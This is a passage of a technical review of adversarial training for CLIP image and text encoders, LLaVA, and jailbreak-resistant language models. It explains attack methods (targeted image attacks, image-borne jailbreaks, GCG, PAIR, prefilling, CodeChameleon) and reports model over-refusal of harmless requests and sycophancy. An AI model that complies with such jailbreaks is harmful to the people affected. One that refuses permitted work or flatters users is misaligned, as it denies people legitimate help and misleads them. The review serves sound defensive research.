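PMG-AFT's 14-point drop in the first group of rows is more likely due to a weak PGD attack than to masking. TeCoA lost almost 17 points in the same tests, and the original CLIP, which had no adversarial training, lost nearly 16. The PGD attack left the original CLIP with 42.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a ten-step attack in Xing's tests left it with 0.8%. On PCAM, PGD lowered accuracy only from 53.4% to 51.6%, while Yu's attack left 0.1%. Wang's group give a PGD formula that moves each pixel in proportion to the gradient instead of using only the gradient's sign. If their code does the same, many of the steps may have been too small.

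That wouldn't explain why their AutoAttack scores are also low. Both groups trained PMG-AFT on TinyImageNet and tested it on the same datasets, but it scored 17.9% in Wang's tests and 30.8% in Yu's. Yu's group used twice the learning rate, which may account for some of the difference.

The choice of test images may account for more. Wang's group report 32.42% clean accuracy on Caltech-101 for the original CLIP, compared with 88.71% in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. The lower figure is 83 out of 256, and many of Wang's other scores are also multiples of 1/256 or 1/512, which suggests small samples. Randomly sampling 256 images would give an error of about six points either way, far less than the 56-point gap. A sample drawn from only a few classes could explain the gap, as could a mistake in the list of class names.

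### The conflict over TGA-ZSR

TGA-ZSR matches maps of where in the picture CLIP finds the correct class. The ViT-B/32 encoder divides an image into 49 patches and computes a vector for each. The dot product of each vector with the embedding of the correct class's text gives a 7-by-7 map, which TGA-ZSR enlarges to the size of the image and normalises. Yu and colleagues noticed that attacks shift the high values in this map to other objects or to the background. With *A* for the fine-tuned model's map and *A*₀ for the frozen CLIP's, their loss is

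$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y,p(x')) + \alpha\,\|A(x')-A_0(x)\|_2 + \beta\,\|A(x)-A_0(x)\|_2$$

Both map terms are reference terms, one for the attacked image and one for the clean image. Under 100-step PGD, the label term alone gave 29.5% robust accuracy. Adding the attacked-image term raised this to 31.7%, and adding the clean-image term raised it to 42.0%.

The clean-image term accounts for about ten of the 12.5 points that the two map terms add to robust accuracy. This is odd, because the term never involves an attacked image and pulls the model towards a reference with almost no robustness. It raised clean accuracy by 6.5 points, as one would expect, but one would also expect it to reduce robustness somewhat.

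Yu's group also set β to 0.05 for PGD but to 0.009 for AutoAttack, so the 42.09% and 30.86% in the table belong to different models. They give no AutoAttack score for the model that reached 42.09%. The 30.86% is close to the PGD accuracy of models trained with β = 0 (31.7%) and β = 0.03 (31.6%). A model with a small β therefore seems about equally robust under both attacks, and the extra ten points appear only with a larger β and a weaker attack. If Xing's group trained with β = 0.05, the collapse to 0.07% would mean that the larger weight produces masking.

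Saturated probabilities probably aren't the mechanism, because TGA-ZSR also kept 38.2% in Xing's tests under the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which compares the logits directly and so avoids the rounding problem. The size of the attack's steps is a better candidate. Yu's group trained and tested with steps of 1/255, which was also the full budget. Starting from an unmodified image, such an attack can only leave each pixel unchanged or move it by the full budget, however many steps it takes. A network might learn to resist these jumps but remain vulnerable to smaller changes, which APGD can find as it shortens its steps. Training on one-step attacks is known to cause a similar failure, called catastrophic overfitting.

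Coarse steps can't be the whole cause, because Xing's group trained with them too, and their TeCoA and AdvFLYP models lost less than two points under AutoAttack. The cause would have to be coarse steps combined with TGA-ZSR's loss function. Some further support comes from doubling the attack budget to 2/255, which cut TGA-ZSR's accuracy under PGD from 37.9% to 9.3%, while TeCoA's fell from 33.8% to 17.9%. Xing and colleagues suggest that TGA-ZSR may have overfitted to the attack strength used in training.

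The TRAG paper's results suggest that the robustness does survive. TGA-ZSR kept 37.66% accuracy at 1/255 and 29.32% at 2/255, with the same budget used for training and attack. The paper used AutoAttack's two APGD variants but not FAB or Square Attack, so accuracy under the full AutoAttack could be lower. But APGD adjusts its own step size and should have exposed the weakness just described. The two groups therefore probably tested models that differ in some important way, perhaps in β, though a fault in one of the tests is also possible. Running AutoAttack's four components separately on both sets of weights would help settle the question.

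Until someone does that, TGA-ZSR's rank depends on the attack. Confidence-aware weighting beat it under AutoAttack, but Naghavian and Tavassolipour don't claim that it did under 100-step PGD or CW.

### FARE's scores

No replication of FARE shows a collapse, but its robust accuracy at 1/255 varies by a factor of two:

| Tested by | Training images | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
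| Yu and colleagues | TinyImageNet | PGD, 100 steps | 59.85% | 18.25% |
| Yu and colleagues | TinyImageNet | AutoAttack | – | 19.78% |
| Xing and colleagues | ImageNet | PGD, 10 steps | 59.45% | 21.92% |
| Xing and colleagues | ImageNet | AutoAttack | 59.45% | 20.97% |
| TRAG paper | ImageNet | Two APGD variants | 61.90% | 38.66% |

The training attack probably explains much of the gap between the last two groups. FARE's original recipe uses ten PGD steps per image. Xing's group used two, and training a baseline against a weaker attack makes a new method look better by comparison. In the TRAG paper, an epoch of FARE took 3.7 times as long as an epoch of TeCoA, which suggests that the TRAG researchers kept the longer attack.

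In Yu's two rows, FARE scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, by almost five points on TinyImageNet. That should rarely happen with a single model, since AutoAttack includes an improved version of PGD. Perhaps the two rows come from different training runs.

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), which proposes a test-time defence, reports that ten-step PGD at 1/255 lowered FARE's accuracy only from 59.6% to 58.4% on general object datasets, and raised it from 27.7% to 28.0% on another group of datasets. A working attack on the model's own gradients shouldn't make it more accurate. Yet the same test cut the original CLIP's accuracy from 76.7% to 4.0% on the general datasets. This pattern would be expected if the attacked images had been made to fool the original CLIP and then shown to every model. A FARE encoder trained at a larger budget would also lose little accuracy at 1/255,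 but that wouldn't explain the rise.

### Larger budgets

The models trained by Xing's group met attacks of only 1/255 in training. Under AutoAttack at larger budgets, their average accuracy was:

| Model | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 32.17% | 16.57% | 2.49% |
| PMG-AFT | 33.89% | 17.00% | 2.26% |
| AdvFLYP | 34.94% | 19.01% | 4.15% |
| AdvFLYP with penalties | 37.74% | 20.35% | 3.98% |

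The benefit of the reference terms disappears as the attack gets stronger. At 1/255, PMG-AFT is 1.7 points more accurate than TeCoA, and the penalties add 2.8 points to AdvFLYP. At 4/255, PMG-AFT is about 0.2 points less accurate than TeCoA, and the penalties lower AdvFLYP's accuracy by about the same amount.

The accuracy that remains at 4/255 is mostly on easy tasks. The basic AdvFLYP model still classifies 21% of Caltech-101 images and 11% of STL-10 images correctly, but less than 1% of the car and food images. PGD also becomes less reliable as a measure of robustness. In relative terms, it overstates PMG-AFT's accuracy by 6% at 1/255 but by almost 100% at 4/255, where accuracy is 4.4% under PGD and 2.3% under AutoAttack.

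In the TRAG paper, models trained and tested at 4/255 kept an accuracy of 14.0% with TeCoA, 17.6% with PMG-AFT, 21.4% with AGFT and 22.2% with TRAG against the two APGD variants. PMG-AFT leads TeCoA by 3.6 points, so a reference can still help at 4/255 if the training attacks are that strong. However, training at this budget loses much more clean accuracy than training at a smaller one.

### Attacks on the text

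All these methods train only the image encoder. In image–text retrieval, an attacker may be able to change the captions as well, and the text encoder is still the original, unprotected one. The TRAG paper tests this with ViT-B/16 models on Flickr30k, where the task is to find the right caption for a picture. BERT-Attack replaces words in the caption with others that a language model considers plausible. Sep-Attack changes the image and the text independently, and Co-Attack coordinates the two changes so that they don't cancel out. Each score below averages how often the model ranks a correct caption first and how often it ranks one in the top ten:

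| Model | No attack | Image only (PGD, 2/255) | BERT-Attack | Sep-Attack | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 81.1% | 60.2% | 41.9% | 26.1% | 51.7% |
| FARE | 87.8% | 68.7% | 53.2% | 33.5% | 55.4% |
| AGFT | 86.7% | 71.7% | 49.8% | 35.0% | 59.0% |
| TRAG | 89.2% | 73.7% | 54.2% | 35.4% | 61.8% |

Changing words does more damage than changing pixels, as one might expect when only the image encoder has been trained for robustness. TRAG scores highest under BERT-Attack, but largely because it also scores higher without the attack. All eight fine-tuned models lose about 35 to 39 points, and FARE loses slightly less than TRAG.

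The Co-Attack scores are too high to serve as a worst case. An attacker who controls both inputs could leave the image unchanged, so the strongest attack on both must lower scores at least as much as any attack on the text alone. Yet every model scores higher under Co-Attack than under BERT-Attack, which changes only the text. Sep-Attack is the more informative test here, though an attack designed for these models might lower the scores further.

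### The minimum test for a new method

A reader should look for at least the following before accepting a claim of robustness:

1. The full AutoAttack, run on the same weights that produced the clean and PGD scores. A gap of more than a few points between PGD and AutoAttack needs an explanation, with a separate score for each component.
2. An attack tailored to the method. For a model trained with a reference, PGD could maximise the distance from the reference's clean embedding, or the whole training loss. Images that fool a similar model, such as TeCoA, are a cheap addition, because they don't depend on the new model's gradients.
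3. Controls that show the attack works. The original CLIP should fall to nearly zero at 1/255, and no model should become more accurate under attack. At a budget of 128/255 an attacker can turn any picture plain grey, so a model that still beats guessing there has defeated the attack without being robust.
4. Baselines retrained with the same budget and number of attack steps, then tested on the same images. With 1,000 images per dataset, sampling error is still about three points either way, which is more than many of the published differences between methods.

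## Does a robust image encoder protect the larger system built on it?

A robust image encoder partly protects a vision-language model against small changes to the image, provided that its vectors stay close to those of the encoder it replaces. Under image attacks of size 2/255, LLaVA with such an encoder keeps roughly half to two-thirds of its score on clean images, while LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder keeps almost none of its score. The encoder can't protect against attacks through the text prompt.

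### Why the encoder can be swapped

LLaVA joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model called Vicuna. It handles a question about a picture as follows:

1. The encoder divides the picture into patches and computes a vector for each. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder produces 256 of them.
2. A small projection layer converts each vector into the form that the language model uses for words.
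3. The language model reads the converted vectors together with the question and writes an answer.

OpenFlamingo uses the same encoder with another language model, which draws on the image vectors through additional attention layers.

In both systems the encoder stayed frozen while the other parts were trained to use its vectors. A new encoder can therefore separate buses from cars and still be useless to LLaVA, if it gives them vectors that the language model learned to associate with something else. FARE avoids this by penalising distance from the original embedding. On 500 clean ImageNet pictures, Schlarmann and colleagues measured an average squared distance of 33 for FARE and 237 for TeCoA, both trained at 2/255. For comparison, an attack at 4/255 moves the original CLIP's embedding by 904 on the same measure.

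FARE's loss applies only to the class token, a single vector that summarises the whole picture, but LLaVA uses the patch vectors from the second-to-last layer. Schlarmann's group tried including all the vectors in the loss, which took more memory and computation but brought no improvement. An attacker can still target the patch vectors directly. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *VEAttack* using only the encoder, without the language model, the question or the correct answer, and badly degraded both captions and answers. They also argue that attacking the class token disturbs the patch vectors less than attacking them directly. If so, FARE trains the encoder against a weaker attack than LLaVA may face.

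### The first demonstration

In 2024, Schlarmann's group put FARE and TeCoA encoders into LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) and OpenFlamingo (9 billion) and left everything else unchanged. They tested the models on four tasks: captioning photographs from COCO and from Flickr30k, and answering questions about pictures (VQAv2) and about text in pictures (TextVQA). The captioning score is CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people and can exceed 100. The question-answering score is accuracy.

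Attacking a system this large is slow, so the attack works in stages. For captioning, it runs 100 steps of APGD in low-precision arithmetic against each of the five reference captions, dropping any image once its score is very low. It then attacks the remaining images again in higher precision, starting from the most damaging change found so far. For question answering, it uses the five most common answers and adds attacks that push the model to output "Maybe" or "Word". On COCO at 2/255, OpenFlamingo with a FARE encoder scored 67.9 under an older single attack and 30.4 under the staged attack, which took about an eighth of the time.

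The averages over the four tasks were:

| Encoder and training budget | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA at 2/255 | LLaVA at 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 17.9 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 19.7 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 18.4 |

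In LLaVA, FARE's average score is nearly ten points higher than TeCoA's on clean images and three to five points higher under attack at 2/255. These averages mix CIDEr captioning scores with percentages, so captioning dominates them. On VQAv2 alone, the two encoders trained at 4/255 were about equal under attack.

Swapping the encoder also lowered LLaVA's performance on clean images. Its accuracy on TextVQA fell from 37.1% to 31.9% with the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 and to 27.6% with the one trained at 4/255. Its score on POPE, which tests for mistakes about which objects a picture contains, fell from 84.5 to 80.8 and 76.3, respectively.

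Schlarmann's group also tested targeted attacks, which try to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. They used six sentences on 25 pictures each, with 10,000 steps per attack. Every attack succeeded against the original CLIP, even at 2/255, where none succeeded against either FARE encoder. At 4/255, 3 of the 150 attacks succeeded against the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, and none succeeded against the one trained at 4/255. With 500 steps instead of 10,000, the attack at 2/255 succeeded against the original CLIP only 59% of the time.

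An attacker can also target a system without access to it by crafting images against another model that shares its encoder. COCO images altered to fool OpenFlamingo cut the score of an unprotected LLaVA from 115.5 to 25.5. The same images did no visible harm to LLaVA with a FARE encoder.

### Robust classification doesn't guarantee a robust LLaVA

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* repeats the experiment with seven encoders trained on ImageNet at 2/255. One of them, QT-AFT, combines feature matching with supervision from captions. In the table below, the LLaVA columns are averages over the same four tasks. The drift column is the squared distance between the fine-tuned and original embeddings of clean images, with each embedding scaled to length one. The drift values come from the smaller ViT-B/32 versions of the encoders.

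| Method | Robust zero-shot accuracy, ViT-L/14 | Drift, ViT-B/32 | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 39.99% | 0.444 | 62.8 | 28.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 43.40% | 0.354 | 57.7 | 26.4 |
| TGA-ZSR | 40.34% | 0.663 | 60.2 | 29.5 |
| AGFT | 46.78% | 0.599 | 63.9 | 27.7 |
| FARE | 45.03% | 0.161 | 72.2 | 45.3 |
| QT-AFT | 45.36% | 0.172 | 73.2 | 44.7 |
| TRAG | 49.54% | 0.242 | 72.4 | 46.6 |

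Under attack, TeCoA scores almost the same here as in the 2024 experiment, but FARE scores 12 points higher than it did then, for unclear reasons. FARE's lead over TeCoA is therefore 17 points rather than five, so the true size of the lead is uncertain.

AGFT is more robust than FARE as a classifier but almost 18 points worse in LLaVA under attack. PMG-AFT comes last in LLaVA, although it also beats FARE in robust classification with ViT-B/32. It does not beat FARE with ViT-L/14, the encoder that LLaVA uses.

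The length of the vectors may be part of the reason, perhaps a small part, because it affects LLaVA but not the losses of TeCoA, PMG-AFT and AGFT. It can't be the whole reason, because TRAG's loss doesn't depend on length either, and TRAG does as well as FARE.

Fitting to one list of classes explains the pattern better. The three encoders that work well in LLaVA drift the least, and all were trained with a penalty on drift, even in directions unrelated to the training classes. AGFT shows why drift matters, because shrinking the similarity gaps is harmless for classification but moves the vectors away from those that LLaVA's projection layer was trained on. Drift doesn't fully predict performance in LLaVA, since PMG-AFT drifts less than TeCoA but does worse.

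In this table, the weaker encoders also lose a larger share of their clean score under attack. AGFT keeps 43% and FARE keeps 63%, though in 2024 the FARE and TeCoA encoders trained at 2/255 both kept just under half. An encoder could protect a classifier better than a language model because the classifier needs protection only in directions that separate its classes, while the language model may respond to changes in many others. Retraining LLaVA's projection layer for the AGFT encoder would show how much of the gap comes from a mismatch between the two and how much from the encoder's own lack of robustness.

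### Adding captions to feature matching

In July 2026, three of the researchers behind PMG-AFT proposed a method that keeps FARE's loss and adds a caption term. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, call it DAFT. For an image with caption *t*, let *t*⁻ be the caption in the same batch, other than *t*, that is most similar to the attacked image. The loss is

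$$L = \max\big(\cos(f(x'),g(t^-)) - \cos(f(x'),g(t)) + a,\; 0\big) + \gamma\,\|f(x')-f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

with *a* = 0.2 and γ = 0.5. If the attacked image has a similarity of 0.25 to its own caption and 0.20 to the closest wrong one, the first term is 0.15. It reaches zero only when the right caption leads by 0.2. That is a demanding target, because CLIP's similarities usually differ by much less.

All the encoders in the comparison were trained on COCO at 4/255. The results in LLaVA, averaged over two captioning and four question-answering datasets, were:

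| Encoder | Captions, clean | Questions, clean | Captions at 2/255 | Questions at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 102.4 | 55.3% | 5.9 | 2.5% |
| TeCoA | 64.7 | 43.0% | 26.6 | 26.1% |
| PMG-AFT | 66.1 | 42.5% | 26.3 | 25.9% |
| FARE | 82.7 | 48.1% | 39.2 | 29.0% |
| DAFT | 80.8 | 47.5% | 41.5 | 30.1% |

Under attack, DAFT scores about two CIDEr points higher than FARE on captioning and one point of accuracy higher on question answering. On clean images, it scores lower than FARE by slightly smaller margins. The captioning gain is larger on COCO, whose captions DAFT trained on, than on Flickr30k. Most of the protection comes from the frozen reference. A model trained with only the caption term scored 30.1 on captioning and 24.2% on question answering under attack.

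Wang's group also report that replacing the captions with class labels, while keeping the reference term, lowers the scores to 26.3 and 25.9%. These scores and the corresponding one for zero-shot classification are identical to PMG-AFT's. The results may therefore be for PMG-AFT itself, whose reference term differs from FARE's, so they are weak evidence that the labels caused the drop. TRAG also trains with class labels and does fine in LLaVA, presumably because its penalty on drift is strong enough to keep the embeddings from moving far.

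### Protecting CLIP's text encoder

The same idea works for text. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, fine-tune CLIP's text encoder with a method called LEAF (Levenshtein efficient adversarial fine-tuning):

$$L(t) = \max_{d(t,t')\le k}\|g(t') - g_0(t)\|_2^2$$

Here *g*₀ is the frozen text encoder and *d* is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. LEAF trains with *k* = 1.

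PGD can't take small steps through text, so LEAF tries random edits instead. It puts a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position that moves the embedding furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there and again keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest. This takes about three seconds per batch of 128 sentences, compared with 15 for the fastest version of Charmer, an older attack. The resulting encoder is nearly as robust as one trained with Charmer.

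The search must also reject changes that create a new English word. Turning "cat" into "car" changes the meaning, and an encoder that learns to ignore the difference performs worse. Without this rule, clean ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%.

With the rule, and with a FARE image encoder alongside, the results for ViT-L/14 were:

| Test | Original text encoder | LEAF |
|---|---|---|
| News topics, clean | 78.7% | 78.0% |
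| News topics, one character changed | 44.5% | 63.2% |
| ImageNet, clean | 74.7% | 72.6% |
| ImageNet, image attack at 2/255 | 47.6% | 46.0% |

LEAF also helps when CLIP is used to find the picture that matches a caption. When two characters in each caption were changed, the original CLIP ranked the right COCO picture first for 30.7% of captions, and the version with two robust encoders did so for 40.2%. On unchanged captions, the two models scored within half a percentage point of each other.

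The new text encoder stays close to the old one, so it can also replace the old one in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL without further training the generator. When a caption contains altered characters, the pictures then match the intended caption better. Abad Rocamora's group didn't test attacks that replace whole words or that change image and text together.

### What an encoder leaves open

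LEAF doesn't protect LLaVA's prompt, because LLaVA passes the prompt directly to its language model without using CLIP's text encoder. Schlarmann's group tested 40 harmful requests together with images designed to make LLaVA comply. With an unaltered image, LLaVA complied with 12 requests using the original encoder and 13 using FARE. Altering the image by up to 16/255 raised this to 24 with the original encoder but only 15 with FARE. FARE therefore blocked most of the altered image's effect, but it didn't reduce compliance when the image was unaltered. At 64/255, LLaVA complied with 36 requests using the original encoder and 23 using FARE, and Schlarmann's group warn that better attacks may do more damage. A robust encoder also wouldn't stop an instruction written legibly in the image, because it is meant to read such text.

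Larger changes to the image also remain a problem. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested LLaVA with a FARE encoder trained at 4/255. Under a staged attack at 8/255, its average caption score fell from 87.6 to 13.0 and its question-answering accuracy from 48.5% to 14.2%. Targeted attacks mostly succeeded again. Malik's group blame the requirement that the encoder stay close to the original CLIP. LLaVA did much better when they retrained it around encoders adversarially pretrained on web-scale data, but those encoders also had far more adversarial training than FARE, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staying close to CLIP.

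Training the rest of the system instead of the encoder doesn't help if the encoder is fragile. When Malik and colleagues kept the original CLIP encoder and trained LLaVA's other parts on attacked images, LLaVA's caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under the staged attack was still zero.

A robust encoder may even help someone attack other systems. Mei and colleagues found that images altered to fool a robust encoder are more likely to fool other vision-language models than images altered to fool an ordinary encoder.

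## Does the method work for language models?

The method works for language models, with a trade-off much like the one in image models. Training against attacks makes a language model comply with far fewer harmful requests, but it also makes the model refuse more harmless ones. Keeping the model's outputs close to those of a frozen copy seems to reduce this over-refusal without removing it. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 2 to 30 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best current systems.

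### From pixels to tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability for every possible next token, so researchers can compute the KL divergence between two models at each token of an answer and add up the results. The attack is harder to apply, because PGD makes small numerical changes, such as adding 1/255 to a pixel value, and words can't be changed that way. Researchers can instead perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, or the activations, the vectors that the model's layers compute from them. PGD works on both, but the perturbed vectors usually don't correspond to any text a user could type. Rewriting the prompt is more realistic, but it makes the worst case much harder to find.

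The measures also differ for language models. An attack that gets a model to comply with harmful requests is called a jailbreak, and most papers report its success rate, the share of those requests for which it works. Usefulness on harmless requests replaces clean accuracy. Some tests of usefulness measure knowledge, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and others count refusals of harmless requests. A model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak, much as a constant classifier satisfies the self-consistency term in TRADES.

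In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), adversarial fine-tuning without harmless examples cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model from 11.5% to about 3% or less. But refusals of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks rose from about 20% to at least 74%, and refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to at least 32%. Refusals of plain harmless prompts barely changed in a control run, so the adversarial data caused the rise.

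### An early version

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, combined two familiar penalties to stop language models such as BERT from overfitting small datasets:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(p(x'),\,p(x)\big) + \mu\, D\big(p(x),\,\tilde p(x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the sequence of embeddings, *L* is the task loss and *D* is the KL divergence summed over both directions. The middle term is the self-consistency term from TRADES. The last term penalises moving away from *p̃*, the output of a model whose weights are a running average of the recent weights.

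The average matters because Jiang's group take only one training step before updating the comparison model. If that model were the one from the previous step, the penalty would have no effect, just as PMG-AFT's reference term has none at the first training step. The average covers roughly the last 100 steps early in training and the last 1,000 later. It slows changes to the model but, unlike a frozen reference, doesn't keep the model close to a fixed point.

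SMART raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and from 84.5% to 85.6% on the much larger MNLI. SMART was meant to improve accuracy on new text and predates the work on jailbreaks.

### Attacks on embeddings

R2D2, an early method for training against jailbreaks, used GCG, an attack that searches over tokens and takes 2,570 passes through the model per update. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaced GCG with ten gradient steps on the prompt's embeddings, which take 20 passes. This new attack looks for a perturbation δ of the embeddings that makes a particular harmful answer *ŷ* likely.

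Their first method, CAT, has no reference model. It raises the probability of a refusal *y* under attack, lowers that of *ŷ*, and preserves usefulness by also training on ordinary conversations. Their second method, CAPO, drops the conversations and adds a frozen reference *q*:

$$L_{\mathrm{CAPO}} = \left(\log\frac{p(y\,|\,x+\delta)}{q(y\,|\,x)} - \log\frac{p(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta)}{q(\hat y\,|\,x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

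At β = 0.25, the last fraction is 2. The loss is then zero when the attacked model's odds of refusing rather than complying are e² (about 7.4) times the frozen model's odds without an attack. A higher ratio raises the loss again, which limits how far training pushes the model toward refusing. The frozen model receives the unattacked prompt because training became unstable when Xhonneux's group gave it the attacked one.

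They tested each model on 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests, so one request is worth 2.5 points:

| Model | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 97.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 65% | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B | 100% | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 100% | 5% | 5% | 15% |
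| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 100% | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Resistance to perturbed embeddings therefore carries over to real text. On Phi-3-Mini, CAPO beats CAT in every column, though a fourth attack, ICL, succeeded 17.5% of the time against CAPO and never against CAT. On Gemma the two methods are about even. The reference model gives no robustness by itself, since training with CAPO but without attacks left GCG's success rate within 2.5 percentage points of its rate against the original model. CAPO's loss also involves only harmful prompts, so it protects behaviour on harmless ones indirectly at best.

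R2D2's low score on harmless requests had gone unnoticed because MMLU and similar tests usually omit chat formatting. With that formatting, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. It also refused "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful requests in its training data are phrased as commands too. The CAT version of Zephyr refused 217 MMLU questions, so CAT did not fully solve the problem.

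### Attacks on activations

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses attacks deeper inside the model. In its jailbreak experiments, PGD perturbs the activations at four layers to make a harmful answer likely, and training teaches the model to refuse anyway. For Llama 3, the loss also penalises KL divergence from the original model on ordinary conversations.

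Here, labelled refusals supply the target for attacked prompts, and the frozen reference is used only on harmless, unattacked ones. In TgRA, by contrast, the reference supplies the target for attacked images. Sheshadri's group had trained an earlier model, Llama 2, directly on the conversations, as in CAT. They report that the KL penalty generally worked better, but give no figures that isolate its effect.

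For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Training | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | PAIR success | Prefilling success | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 63.8% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Refusals, no attacks | 100% | 63.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| Refusals, embedding and activation attacks | 99.8% | 61.3% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |

The model seems to lose almost nothing on harmless requests, but a harder test gave a different result. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama 3 with the same kind of attack and tested it on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Refusals rose from 10.0% to 38.4%. Their retraining may differ from the original recipe, but the choice of harmless prompts probably explains most of the difference in results.

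Chen's group were mainly concerned with unfamiliar attacks. They attribute models' failures against these to the attack used in training, which pushes the model towards one kind of harmful answer at a time. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) notes that adversarially trained models still fail when someone simply rewords or translates a harmful request. It attributes this to small, fixed training sets, so its method, DAT, draws harmful requests from a generative model instead.

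Their own attack learns, without a target answer, a set of directions to add to the activations in an early layer, and measures the average shift that each causes in a later layer. It maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix whose columns are these shifts, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Two shifts of length 1 score about 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles, so the search favours directions that change the model's behaviour in different ways. A shift must also be similar across prompts, or it cancels out in the average.

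With *v* for one of these directions, the loss for a harmful prompt *x*<sub>h</sub> and a harmless prompt *x*<sub>b</sub> is

$$L = -\log p(\text{refusal}\,|\,x_h, v) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\,|\,x_b)\,\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,x_b, v)\big)$$

The fine-tuned model processes the harmless prompt with the perturbation, and the reference model processes it without the perturbation. This is TgRA's second term, restricted to harmless prompts. It trains the model to stay helpful under the same perturbation that it must resist on harmful prompts.

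The attack scores below are averages over seven jailbreaks, on a scale where 100 is the most harmful. Refusals are on OR-Bench.

| Model | Defence | Attack score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 29.4 | 5.6% |
| | Targeted latent training | 10.2 | 21.5% |
| | DAT | 8.7 | 15.4% |
| | Chen and colleagues | 4.1 | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 15.7 | 10.0% |
| | Targeted latent training | 6.6 | 38.4% |
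| | DAT | 6.3 | 27.4% |
| | Chen and colleagues | 4.2 | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 50.8 | 1.2% |
| | Targeted latent training | 12.7 | 4.7% |
| | DAT | 10.9 | 3.3% |
| | Chen and colleagues | 5.3 | 4.2% |

Much of the improvement is against CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as code. On Qwen, the four earlier defences lowered the attack's score only from 23.3 to about 19 or 20, while the new defence lowered it to 6.3. The variety of directions seems to matter more than their number, since the 64 most dissimilar directions protected the model as well as all 512.

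Even with the reference term, refusals of harmless prompts at least doubled on Qwen and more than tripled on Mistral. The true increase may be larger, because Chen's training data included other prompts from OR-Bench.

### Consistency training

Many failures of language models depend on irrelevant additions to a prompt. A model may answer a question correctly but switch to a wrong answer when the user favours it, which is called sycophancy. It may refuse a harmful request but comply when the request is part of a role-play. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat both as the same problem. The original model already responds well to the plain prompt *x*, so they train it to respond the same way to the manipulated prompt *x′*.

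One version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works on outputs. Chua and colleagues had introduced it to reduce biased reasoning. The original model answers each plain prompt once, before training, and the model then learns to give that answer *y* to the manipulated prompt:

$$L_{\mathrm{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log p\big(y_t \,|\, x',\, y_{<t}\big), \qquad y \sim q(\cdot\,|\,x)$$

Averaged over the answers the original model might give, this equals the KL divergence of *p*(·|*x′*) from *q*(·|*x*) plus a constant. BCT is therefore prediction matching with a clean reference input, as in TgRA and AGFT. The main difference is that BCT takes its manipulated prompts from a prepared collection instead of searching for the worst case.

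The other version, activation consistency training (ACT), is a form of feature matching. It penalises the squared distance between the activations *h* of the model in training and the activations *h*⁰ of the original:

$$L_{\mathrm{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{t,l}(x') - h^0_{t,l}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

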